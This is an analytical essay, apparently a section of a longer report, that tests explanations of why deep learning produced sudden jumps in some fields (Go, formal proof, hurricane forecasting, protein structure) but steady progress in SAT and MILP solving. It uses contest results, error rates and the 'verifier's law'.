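### AlexNet on the same scale

The same test is worth applying to the 2012 ImageNet contest, which made solver progress look slow. Entrants write programs that label photographs. In 2010 and 2011, every team got at least 25 percent of the labels wrong. In 2012, AlexNet got 16.4 percent wrong, while every other team still got at least 25 percent wrong.

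AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures AlexNet's jump on three scales. The jump equals 3 years of earlier progress in the raw error rate, 4 years in its logarithm, and 6 years in its reciprocal. The logarithm and reciprocal are arguably fairer measures, since going from 50 percent errors to 49 is much easier than going from 2 percent to 1. All three figures are below the ten years that would make the jump a discontinuity.

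The baseline is very short, however. The contest had run only twice before, so the "earlier rate" is the difference between two results. AlexNet's error rate was nearly 9 points below 25 percent, which puts it a little over 3 years ahead if the earlier rate was 2 points a year, and more than 10 years ahead if it was 0.75 points. One slightly better or worse entry in 2010 could have changed the conclusion, and AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier trend entirely ambiguous.

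Taken at face value, the scores put AlexNet 3 to 6 years ahead of its field and the winning SAT solver of 2020 about 4 years ahead of its own, so the two jumps were about equally large by this measure. The fields differed more in what came next. Other vision teams switched to deep networks and error rates kept falling fast for several years, while similar networks spread through speech recognition and translation. By contrast, the winning SAT solver of 2022 solved only five more of the 2022 instances than the 2020 winner did.

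## Does exact checking speed up learning or make it unnecessary?

One explanation for the steady progress of solvers is that exact checking had already let search make the gains that learning brought to other fields. Many AI researchers would instead expect SAT to have been one of the first fields that deep learning transformed, because they think networks are easiest to train on tasks whose answers can be checked quickly and exactly.

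### The verifier's law

This view draws on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. Nobody has to write a solution or grade the attempts by hand. Since 2024 the method has brought large gains in mathematics and programming.

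The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), proposed a general rule: a task is easier to train AI on the easier its solutions are to verify. He names five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The check follows the real quality of a solution closely, with little noise.
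5. The reward is continuous, so it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. Any proposed packing is easy to measure, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon is slightly better. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose and revise programs, has worked on this problem. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

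In *Verifiability* (2025), Karpathy reaches a similar rule by asking whether an AI can practice a task. To practice, the AI must be able to start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. He contrasts this with 1980s computing, when the best predictor of automation was whether a programmer could specify the task as a fixed procedure.

Wei's historical evidence can't show that AI improves more slowly on tasks that are hard to check, because it includes almost no such tasks. He points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also notes that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular.

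### SAT and the five conditions

How well SAT meets the conditions depends on whether the network is meant to produce an assignment, a proof that no assignment exists, or a heuristic that helps an ordinary solver.

| Condition | Assignment | Proof of unsatisfiability | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a fixed set of formulas |
| Check takes seconds | Yes | Not always: the 2020 contest allowed 12.5 hours | Rarely, because the solver has to run |
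| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough processors |
| Little noise | Yes | Yes, apart from faulty checkers | No, because running times depend partly on luck |
| Continuous reward | No | No | Yes: running time or number of guesses |

The number of satisfied clauses is a poor guide to finding a solution, even though it looks like a continuous reward, because an assignment that satisfies nearly all the clauses can be far from any solution. If every clause has three different variables, even a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. Heuristics can be given a useful graded score, but scoring one on a hard formula can take an hour or more.

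But the lack of a continuous reward does not explain why learning had so little effect. Wei notes that most benchmarks also lack one, and suggests averaging pass/fail results over many problems to get one. AI has made rapid progress on mathematical proofs even though a proof is either valid or not.

A better reason is that both rules are about how easily a network can learn a task, not whether it will beat the program people already use. SAT solving is easy to verify, but programmers had also specified a method for it, clause learning. In Karpathy's terms, the older kind of software had automated the task before the newer kind arrived.

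### Fast checks and good guesses

The two sides may both be right if checking helps any method that tries candidates, while learning adds a jump only where good candidates are hard to find. Suppose a program checks k candidates a second and each has a chance p of being good. The average time to find a good one is:

time = 1 / (p × k)

Fast checking raises k. A network raises p but lowers k because it takes time to run. This trade-off is another form of the break-even rule for learned heuristics.

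If one candidate in a trillion is good and a program checks a million a second, finding a good one takes about 12 days. A network that raises the share of good candidates to one in 10,000 cuts that to 100 seconds, even if it slows the search to 100 candidates a second. But if one candidate in ten is good to begin with, the program alone takes a hundred-thousandth of a second, and even a network that produced only good candidates would take a thousand times longer.

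Exact checking comes closer to making learning unnecessary in CDCL solvers, where even a bad guess soon leads to a useful conflict. It should come closer to speeding up learning in Go and formal mathematics.

### Go and the problem of judging a position

Chess and Go both have exact rules, so comparing them shows what else matters. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per turn in chess and 250 in Go, and game lengths of about 80 and 150 moves. That makes roughly 10^123 possible games of chess and 10^360 of Go. No program can search either game to the end, so programs must stop partway and estimate who is winning.

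In chess, programmers could write a good estimate of a position's value by hand, starting from the value of the pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and Tian and Zhu (2015) observed shortly before AlphaGo's debut that a single stone could drastically change the value of a position. The best Go programs therefore estimated a position's value by playing thousands of partly random games from it and counting the wins. These programs had reached strong amateur level, still far behind professionals, and by Grace's earlier estimate were gaining about one stone in strength a year.

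DeepMind's AlphaGo added learned judgment. One network, trained on 30 million positions from human games, predicted the next move correctly 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. It took 3 milliseconds to suggest a move, while the simple rule used in AlphaGo's fast simulated games took 2 microseconds. A slowdown of 1,500 times would ruin a SAT solver, but in Go the better moves justified it. After further training against earlier versions of itself, the network won 85 percent of its games without any search against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 games per move.

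A second network estimated the winner directly. A single estimate was nearly as accurate as playing out games with the strong move network but needed 15,000 times less computation. AlphaGo combined both networks with search, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion 5–0.

According to the paper, people had expected this to take at least another decade. That expectation doesn't establish what the trend was, and the size of the jump is hard to measure. The table below gives a rough estimate in amateur ranks, with one rank per handicap stone and 230 Elo points per rank, the figure Silver and colleagues use for amateur play. The later ratings come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017).

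| Step | Evidence | Ranks gained |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone to AlphaGo on one machine, 2015 | Won 77% of games while giving four stones | 4.9 |
| One machine to many, 2015 | Won 77% of games | 0.9 |
| To the version that beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 595 Elo points | 2.6 |
| To AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 1,119 Elo points | 4.9 |
| To AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 327 Elo points | 1.4 |

The 2015 version was about five years ahead of a trend of one stone a year, which is too little to count as a discontinuity here. The whole series of versions gained nearly 15 ranks in two or three years, which would put it more than ten years ahead. That total is doubtful because a rank near the top of the scale is probably worth more than 230 points, and because the newer programs played on special chips. The starting trend is also uncertain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*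 (Grace, 2020) reports a warning that the early data are poor because Go programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The change in slope is much clearer than the size of any single jump.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, shows how exact rules can help learning. The rules of Go determined the winner of each game. For each move, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by its network. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so training adjusted the network to match the search. The improved network then guided a stronger search.

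Search remained essential after training. The fully trained network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its top-ranked move without searching, and 5,185 when it guided a search. Using a neural network also let Go programs benefit from advances in image recognition. Switching to a residual network, a design developed in that field, raised the rating by over 600 points.

The same approach had less room to improve chess programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) acknowledges that these programs were already superhuman, though highly tuned to their game. When Stockfish later adopted a small neural network, the gain was equivalent to a little under two years of progress. The rules of chess are as exact as those of Go, so exactness can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that chess programs already had better hand-written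 rules for evaluating positions.

### Lean and the problem of proposing a step

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls Lean's compiler an "incorruptible referee". A user proves a theorem with a series of tactics, short commands that each transform what remains to be proved. Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't work, and its small trusted core verifies the finished proof.

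Checking in Lean is as exact as in SAT, but there are many more possible steps. A SAT solver's next guess has two options for each unassigned variable, while a Lean tactic can introduce any expression that a mathematician could write. For instance, a standard proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, although the theorem doesn't mention factorials. A program that tried expressions at random would hardly ever find this one.

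DeepMind built AlphaProof to learn such steps. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe the training:

1. A network with 3 billion parameters learns from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, then from 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs.
2. A language model translates about a million ordinary problems into 80 million Lean statements. A wrong translation is still useful, since AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove whatever it says.
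3. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search uses both to look for a proof or disproof.
4. The network trains on the successful attempts, and the system discards the failures.
5. The cycle repeats, with priority for new problems and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time.

The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks), and the main training took another 80,000. When a problem is especially hard, AlphaProof can also generate hundreds of thousands of variants of it and train on those before trying again. The next table shows the share of problems solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO, the leading contest for school students), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest.

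| Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system in the comparison had solved 5.3 percent of the Putnam problems. Searching 360 times as long added only 10 to 12 percentage points, so more search was a poor substitute for better suggestions. The clearest evidence comes from comparing AlphaProof at different stages of training. The final version solved about 30 percent of the Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, and early versions could not match that even with far more search. This fits the idea that learning helps most where search lacks good candidates.

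However, an exact check was not enough by itself. After training on variants, AlphaProof solved 76 percent of the number theory problems and 73 percent of the algebra problems, but only 20 percent of those in combinatorics, which concerns counting and arrangements. The translation model was also weakest in combinatorics. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, it correctly translated 77 percent of the number theory problems and 81 percent of the algebra problems, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. Poorly translated training problems may therefore explain part of the gap, though combinatorics may also be harder to express and prove in Lean.

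At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42, which was in the silver-medal range and one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into Lean, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days. The two unsolved problems were both in combinatorics.

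Other systems soon went further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a system that combines Lean with informal reasoning, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2025 Putnam, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Some of these systems have since formalized solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

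OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold in 2025, with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English for people to grade. That level of skill therefore did not require a formal proof checker, although training on problems with checkable answers had helped such models learn to reason. Lean can be used after a proof is found. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, whose original proofs AI had helped to find. The resulting complete Lean proofs contain 258 lemmas and theorems.

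### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about sudden progress, forecast whether an AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

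Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though both men had thought the result unlikely. He had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, and Christiano had agreed in advance to credit him with one bit of evidence for this. Someone who had trusted the two equally would then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano.

Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the "hardest problem". To avoid arguments, he fixed a rule for choosing it: usually problem 6, but problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 algebra. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But problem 3 counted as the hardest under the rule, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and AlphaProof did not solve it. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and the OpenAI and Google models both failed to solve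 it. Christiano expected AI to take longer to solve the hardest problems than to win a gold medal, and results through 2025 fit that.

He had warned that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no clear trend to extrapolate. For the same reason, AlphaProof is a less clean test of learning. DeepMind used far more computation than academic groups could afford, so some of the improvement may come from the larger budget. It is also unclear what a similar effort would achieve for SAT, since NeuroCore trained on about 150,000 examples, while AlphaProof had some 80 million statements to work on.

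### How much a pass or fail can teach

Even an unlimited supply of exact checks has a drawback as training material. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass/fail result is:

information = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit of information on average, when the success rate is one half. The average falls to 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1 percent and to 0.01 bits at 0.1 percent.

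Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail results with ordinary language-model training, in which a model predicts the next token of a text. In ordinary training, each token offers about 3 bits. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a pass or fail learns at most 0.0001 bits per token, and on a task that takes a million tokens the limit is a hundred times lower. The article presents these figures as upper limits on what a model could learn, and adds that a bit about whether a solution works may be worth more than a bit about a hasty forum comment. It tentatively concludes that reinforcement learning of this kind produces deep ability in the tasks it covers but little general ability.

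When AlphaGo's developers trained its winner-prediction network on every position from a set of human games, the network memorized the results, because all the positions in a game share one result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They fixed this by generating 30 million self-play games and training on a single position from each, which made the two errors nearly equal.

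The successful systems all had ways around the limit. In self-play the opponent is equally strong, so each side wins about half the time from the first game, and AlphaGo Zero also learned from the search at every move. AlphaProof prioritizes problems it solves only some of the time, because their results carry more information. Its earlier training on human mathematics also mattered, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. If a model succeeds once per thousand attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has only a 6 percent chance of containing a success.

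In SAT, exact checking helps both search and learning, but it helps search far more. Each of the 50 million or so conflicts in a long run gives the solver a new clause, while a network that learns only whether the run succeeded gets at most one bit. The network's advantage is that it can reuse what it learns on other formulas, but only on similar ones.

### Tasks without a checker

If verifiability matters as much as Wei and Karpathy think, AI should be improving more slowly on tasks that no program can grade. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They write that AI has advanced rapidly on research tasks with a checkable result, but when they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. These are first results, and the group plans to repeat the tests as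 models improve.

The chasm supports the verifier's law as a guide to what AI will learn to do well. It is weaker evidence about when a trend will break, since SAT solving is on the verifiable side and still improved at its old pace. Deep learning could transform Go and formal proof because both offered exact feedback and existing programs still lacked good judgment or good ideas.

Many jobs also mix the two kinds of task. Hubert and colleagues point out that research mathematics includes building new theories and that mathematical taste remains an open problem for AI. Even counting successes can require human judgment. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) examines a project in which AI screened 700 conjectures labeled "open" in a database of Erdős problems and experts then reviewed the results. The project's 13 successes include answers that were already in the literature. Lean can check a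 proof of any of the 700, but not whether someone has already published one.

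## What each explanation predicts, tested on other domains

SAT and MILP cannot settle which of the five explanations is right, because the two fields are alike in the features that might explain their steady progress. Other fields share only some of these features, so an explanation that works for solvers can fail there. Testing the explanations this way means turning each one into a forecast that uses only what people could have known about a field before deep learning reached it:

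- Search: a jump is likely where a program cannot check candidate answers exactly and quickly while it works.
- Data: a jump is likely where a large stock of similar examples exists, or where a program can produce one.
- Engineering: a jump is likely where few people have spent long improving the existing programs.
- Hardware: a jump is likely where most of the work is regular arithmetic of the kind GPUs do well.
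- Scores: a jump is likely to show where a modest improvement moves the usual score a lot.

The table compares these predictions with what happened. A field counts as having jumped if, within a few years, AI methods put it at least about five years ahead of its earlier trend. Where there was no clear trend, it counts if AI methods did things far beyond what earlier programs could do. This test is looser than the ten-year test for a discontinuity, which Go and hurricane forecasting may not pass. A dash means the explanation makes no prediction.

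| Domain | What happened | Search | Data | Engineering | Hardware | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical SAT | No jump up to 2023 | hit | hit | hit | hit | miss |
| MILP | Probably no jump up to 2020 | hit | hit | hit | hit | – |
| Go | Much faster progress from 2015 | hit | hit | miss | – | – |
| Formal proof | Large jump in 2024, no clear earlier trend | miss | hit | hit | – | – |
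| Hurricane tracks | About eight to ten years ahead of physics models | hit | hit | miss | hit | – |
| Protein structure | More than ten years ahead by 2020 | hit | hit | miss | hit | – |
| Open problems in theory | AI solved several in 2026 | miss | – | – | – | hit |

Some of these marks are debatable. The search explanation gets formal proof wrong because it predicts that learning should be unnecessary there, since Lean checks every step immediately. A narrower rule, that learning adds a jump only where good candidates are hard to find, would correct both of its wrong predictions. But that rule comes from Go and Lean, so they can't also be evidence for it.

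The scores explanation has so many dashes because it addresses only whether a jump would be visible, not whether one would happen. It gets SAT wrong because contest scores were sensitive enough to show a jump, and none appeared.

### A day of extra hurricane warning

Weather forecasting had as much engineering behind it as almost any use of computers. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes programs that solve the equations of air flow and heat at about half a billion points per time step. It attributes the field's progress to a steady accumulation of knowledge and technology, with few breakthroughs. The engineering explanation would have predicted that progress would continue in the same gradual way.

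In August 2026 Google DeepMind published results for an AI model whose three-day hurricane forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain of about a day, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP story carried by eNCA. The usual estimate of the older rate of progress, from Bauer and colleagues, is about a day per decade. At that rate, the gain equals ten years of progress at once, which is exactly the threshold for a discontinuity.

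But the two figures measure different things. Bauer and colleagues compared the predicted and actual heights at which air pressure outside the tropics falls to 500 hectopascals, about five kilometers up. A forecast can get this broad pattern right and still predict the wrong location for a hurricane.

The record of official Atlantic forecasts is a closer match, because it measures the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions. 13News Now, a Virginia television station, reports that the average five-day error in 2020 and 2021 was about the same as the average two-day error in the 1990s. That is a gain of three days of lead time in roughly 25 years, or about one day every eight years.

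Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) makes the best-matched comparison, plotting the AI model's three-day errors alongside those of two leading physics-based systems over the years, one for position and the other for wind strength. On both measures, the AI model's improvement equals about a decade of progress at the rate of the past 20 years. The developers made this comparison themselves, but the official Atlantic record gives a similar result. The gain over physics models was therefore about eight to ten years, which is at or just below the threshold.

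The answer also depends on which incumbent the AI model had to beat. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center weigh many models against one another to produce official forecasts, which had been better than any single physics model. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that in the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model was only slightly more accurate than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was clearly more accurate than them from 48 to 120 hours ahead.

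Even these comparisons may understate the gain, because the center's forecasters began using AI models midway through that season. The official eastern Pacific forecasts set accuracy records from one to five days ahead, after the long decline in errors had leveled off for several years. AI may have helped, although the storms were somewhat easier to predict than usual. By early September 2026, DeepMind's model was more accurate than the official track forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

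The change from physics to learning also took more than one step. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) introduced FGN, the design behind the new model, and measured its gain of about a day against GenCast, an earlier DeepMind neural network. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared later versions of both with a physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. GenCast tracked 78 percent of storms better than the physics ensemble did, and FGN tracked 61 percent of storms better than GenCast did. The two papers don't make clear which step was larger, and each may have been worth less than ten years of progress over the best forecasts of the time.

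### What the weather archive contained

Every day's weather adds to an archive of examples that all follow the same physical laws. DeepMind trained its hurricane model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. Such models contain no physics equations. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that they find patterns in historical records that a person could not extract.

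Physics was still essential to training the AI models, because much of the archive consists of reanalysis. Weather stations, ships and satellites leave large gaps, so a forecasting center produces a complete global record by running a physics-based model over past decades and correcting it with the available observations. Dan Brown, who heads the hurricane center's operations division, also says in the AFP story that the AI models trained on a baseline built with physics-based models.

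The engineering explanation predicts that decades of work on existing programs should make them hard to replace. In weather forecasting, nearly the opposite happened, because that work produced the training data for the models that replaced them. SAT solvers also produce records of their runs, but these help less with new problems.

The search explanation fits weather well. Meteorologists score every forecast against what happens, which gives a model plenty of feedback to train on. But that feedback arrives days too late for a program to search by trying a million forecasts and keeping the correct one.

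The hardware explanation also makes a correct prediction, but for the wrong reason. Simulating the atmosphere is mostly regular arithmetic on a grid, so one would have expected faster chips to help by allowing a finer grid. DeepMind's model instead uses a grid of about 28 kilometers, coarser than specialized hurricane models use, and produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind calls the model's accuracy at this resolution an open research question.

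Hurricane forecasting provides a separate test of the data explanation within the same field. A storm's path depends mainly on large air currents, which reanalysis records well, but its wind strength depends on a small core where reanalysis tends to underestimate the winds. If the data explanation is right, networks trained only on reanalysis should predict paths well and wind strength poorly.

AI models have mostly been better at forecasting the tracks of tropical cyclones than their intensity. *TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI models on the storms of 2023 and found that they predicted tracks skillfully but needed further processing or special training to give realistic wind speeds. Their intensity forecasts often did worse than simple baselines, such as assuming that a storm's strength would not change. *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*,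 from the European weather center ECMWF, reports that the center's AI model is substantially better than its physics model at tracking tropical cyclones but tends to under-predict their strength.

DeepMind added the storm records, which contain direct estimates of peak wind, to its training data. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its model was the best available at predicting intensity and about as good as the official forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues report that in the eastern Pacific, specialized physics models still beat it for forecasts more than two days ahead. DeepMind had also changed the network's design, so the records may not fully explain the model's performance. But the data explanation predicts this pattern, and neither engineering nor hardware explains why the same networks should predict a storm's path well and its strength badly.

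### A blind contest for protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Researchers have tried since the 1970s to calculate it from the sequence of amino acids, and since 1994 a contest called CASP has measured their progress every two years. The organizers release the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out but not yet published. Nobody can tune a program to the answers, so CASP is a cleaner test than a contest that reuses old instances.

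The main score is called GDT. The organizers lay the predicted shape over the real one and count how many amino acids lie close to their true positions, using four limits measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter):

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström of the right place, P2 the percentage within two, and so on. If the four percentages are 50, 70, 85 and 95, the score is their average, 75. A score of about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory result.

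On the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy from, the best team's median score stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored about 59 in 2018, and the redesigned AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. Suppose the earlier trend had been a gain of two points a year, which is more generous than the record of that decade. The formula for discontinuities then gives:

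2018: (59 − 40) / 2 − 2 = 7.5 years

2020: (87 − 59) / 2 − 2 = 12 years

Even with this generous baseline, the 2020 result was a discontinuity that followed an already large jump. The figures are rough because the proteins change from one contest to the next, but a difference in difficulty can't explain the result. All the teams in 2020 faced the same proteins, and AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97.

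If engineering were decisive, protein structure prediction should not have jumped, because around a hundred research groups entered each CASP contest and some had been improving their programs since the 1990s. In 2008, D. E. Shaw Research built Anton, a supercomputer designed to simulate how molecules move. It allowed much longer simulations of small proteins than before, but predictions of the hard CASP targets stayed poor. The hardware explanation again correctly predicted a jump, but it implied that the jump would come from faster simulation, when it came from deep networks.

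Researchers had no quick, exact way to check a predicted protein structure, because the formulas for a protein's energy are approximate and a wrong shape can score as well as the right one. But a lot of data already existed. By 2020, laboratories had deposited about 170,000 structures in a public archive, and databases held the sequences of many more proteins whose structures were unknown.

Those sequences help predict which amino acids touch in the folded protein, because a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other. A program can line up the same protein from many species, find the positions that change together, and infer that they are close. The best group's precision in predicting these contacts rose from 27 percent in 2014 to 47 percent in 2016, before AlphaFold appeared, and then to 70 percent in 2018. Deep learning had begun to help by 2016, so the jump built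 up over several contests.

AlphaFold 2 also provides a test in which only the amount of data changes. In its developers' tests, accuracy fell substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences were available for a protein. The program, the chips and the scoring were the same for every protein, so they can't explain the drop.

### A theorem about SAT that solvers cannot use

In October 2026, AI systems made a large theoretical advance on SAT itself. The result concerns 3-SAT, in which no clause has more than three literals. Trying every assignment for n variables takes about 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n steps. By 2019 researchers had lowered the base to about 1.31, but the time still grew exponentially.

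The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in time 2^o(n), where o(n) is any quantity that becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. Chen, Scheder and colleagues (2013) wrote that most researchers did not believe such an algorithm exists. Many proofs that other problems are hard rely on the hypothesis.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens. Both companies' algorithms count all of a formula's solutions, as well as deciding whether one exists. The refutation does not settle P versus NP, since the new algorithms still take more than polynomial time.

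By the usual formula, this was a very large discontinuity. The running time of the 1985 method can also be written as 2^(0.69n), and that of the best 2019 methods as 2^(0.39n), so the coefficient of n fell by about 0.009 a year. At that rate, it would have taken another 43 years to reach zero. The new result, which allows a coefficient as close to zero as anyone likes, came after seven years, about 36 years early.

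OpenAI's result had no effect on how fast anyone could solve a formula. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The version that achieves the main theorem's bound needs at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so the algorithm does an exhaustive search on any formula that could fit in a computer.

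A simpler example shows how an algorithm can be better in theory and useless in practice. Suppose an old method takes 2^n steps on a formula with n variables, and a new one takes 2^(n/2 + 1000). For large n, the new method is faster by an astronomical factor. But it is faster only above 2,000 variables, where both methods need more than 2^2000 steps, which no computer could finish. The new method can't finish on smaller formulas either, because it always needs more than 2^1000 steps.

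Theorems of this kind hide such costs in their constants. Cook quotes a simplified version by Shiva Kintali, in which the time for n variables and m clauses is at most:

C × (n + m + 1)^c × 2^(εn)

ε can be as small as we like, but C and c depend on it, and the theorem does not limit how large they become. The improvement also increases slowly as formulas grow. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log(n)). Doubling the divisor √log(n) requires raising n to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand variables to a trillion.

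The theorem and the SAT contests also concern different formulas. The hypothesis was about the hardest formulas of each size, while contest formulas come largely from real designs and puzzles, and many have structure that clause learning can exploit. Solvers solved large industrial formulas while researchers still believed the hypothesis, and its failure doesn't make those formulas easier.

Szeider's threshold applies to OpenAI's algorithm, not to every possible successor, and such figures can improve quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the model's construction gave about n^(1 + ε) pairs with ε around 10^−38, far too small to notice for any set of points anyone could draw. Soon afterward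 the mathematician Will Sawin raised the exponent to about 1.014. A similar improvement to the 3-SAT algorithm would be remarkable but could still leave it far from useful.

Solver performance has to improve on thousands of different formulas, one speedup at a time, whereas a theorem needs only one correct argument, which a proof checker can confirm. An open problem is also scored as either solved or unsolved, so this is the one domain where the explanation based on scores predicts correctly.

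### Linear programming in theory and in practice

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written solution to a similar question, whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm. Such an algorithm takes a number of arithmetic steps that is at most some fixed power of the number of variables and constraints. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls this one of the two big open problems in optimization. For earlier algorithms with a polynomial guarantee, the maximum number of steps could depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem had, so replacing a coefficient of 3 with 3.14159265 could raise it.

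The new algorithm removes this dependence, but it seldom slowed down users of linear programming. Interior-point methods typically finish in a few dozen steps however many digits the numbers have. A better worst-case bound does not speed up the typical case, and the new algorithm's steps could easily take long enough to cancel any advantage.

OpenAI also released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The simplex method moves along these edges, so the disproof means that on some problems and from some starting corners, every version of the method needs an enormous number of moves. Simplex remains as fast as before on the problems people solve in practice.

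The same gap between theory and practice appeared earlier in linear programming. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but simplex remained much faster in practice. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 interior-point method had a polynomial guarantee and also showed practical promise, and after years of engineering its descendants became standard. The 2026 algorithm could start a similar process. By contrast, the methods that recently moved large linear programs to GPUs have weaker worst-case guarantees than the ellipsoid and interior-point methods, but they were useful within a few years because each step takes so little computation.

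### How much seven cases can show

The data explanation has the best record in the table, with six correct predictions and none wrong. The search explanation got five right and two wrong, but predicting a jump in every field would have done equally well. The engineering explanation got three right and three wrong, which is no better than chance.

SAT and MILP must also be excluded from the count, because their steady progress prompted the explanations. AI methods produced a jump in all five remaining fields, so a rule that always predicts a jump would be right every time. Correct predictions in these fields are therefore weak evidence for any explanation. Wrong predictions are more informative. The engineering explanation wrongly predicted steady progress in Go, hurricane forecasting and protein structure.

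The fields are in the table partly because AI's success made them famous. Progress jumped in four fields with plenty of data (Go, formal proof, hurricane forecasting and protein structure prediction). If deep learning made little difference in eight other data-rich fields and nobody wrote about it, the true rate of jumps among data-rich fields would be four in twelve.

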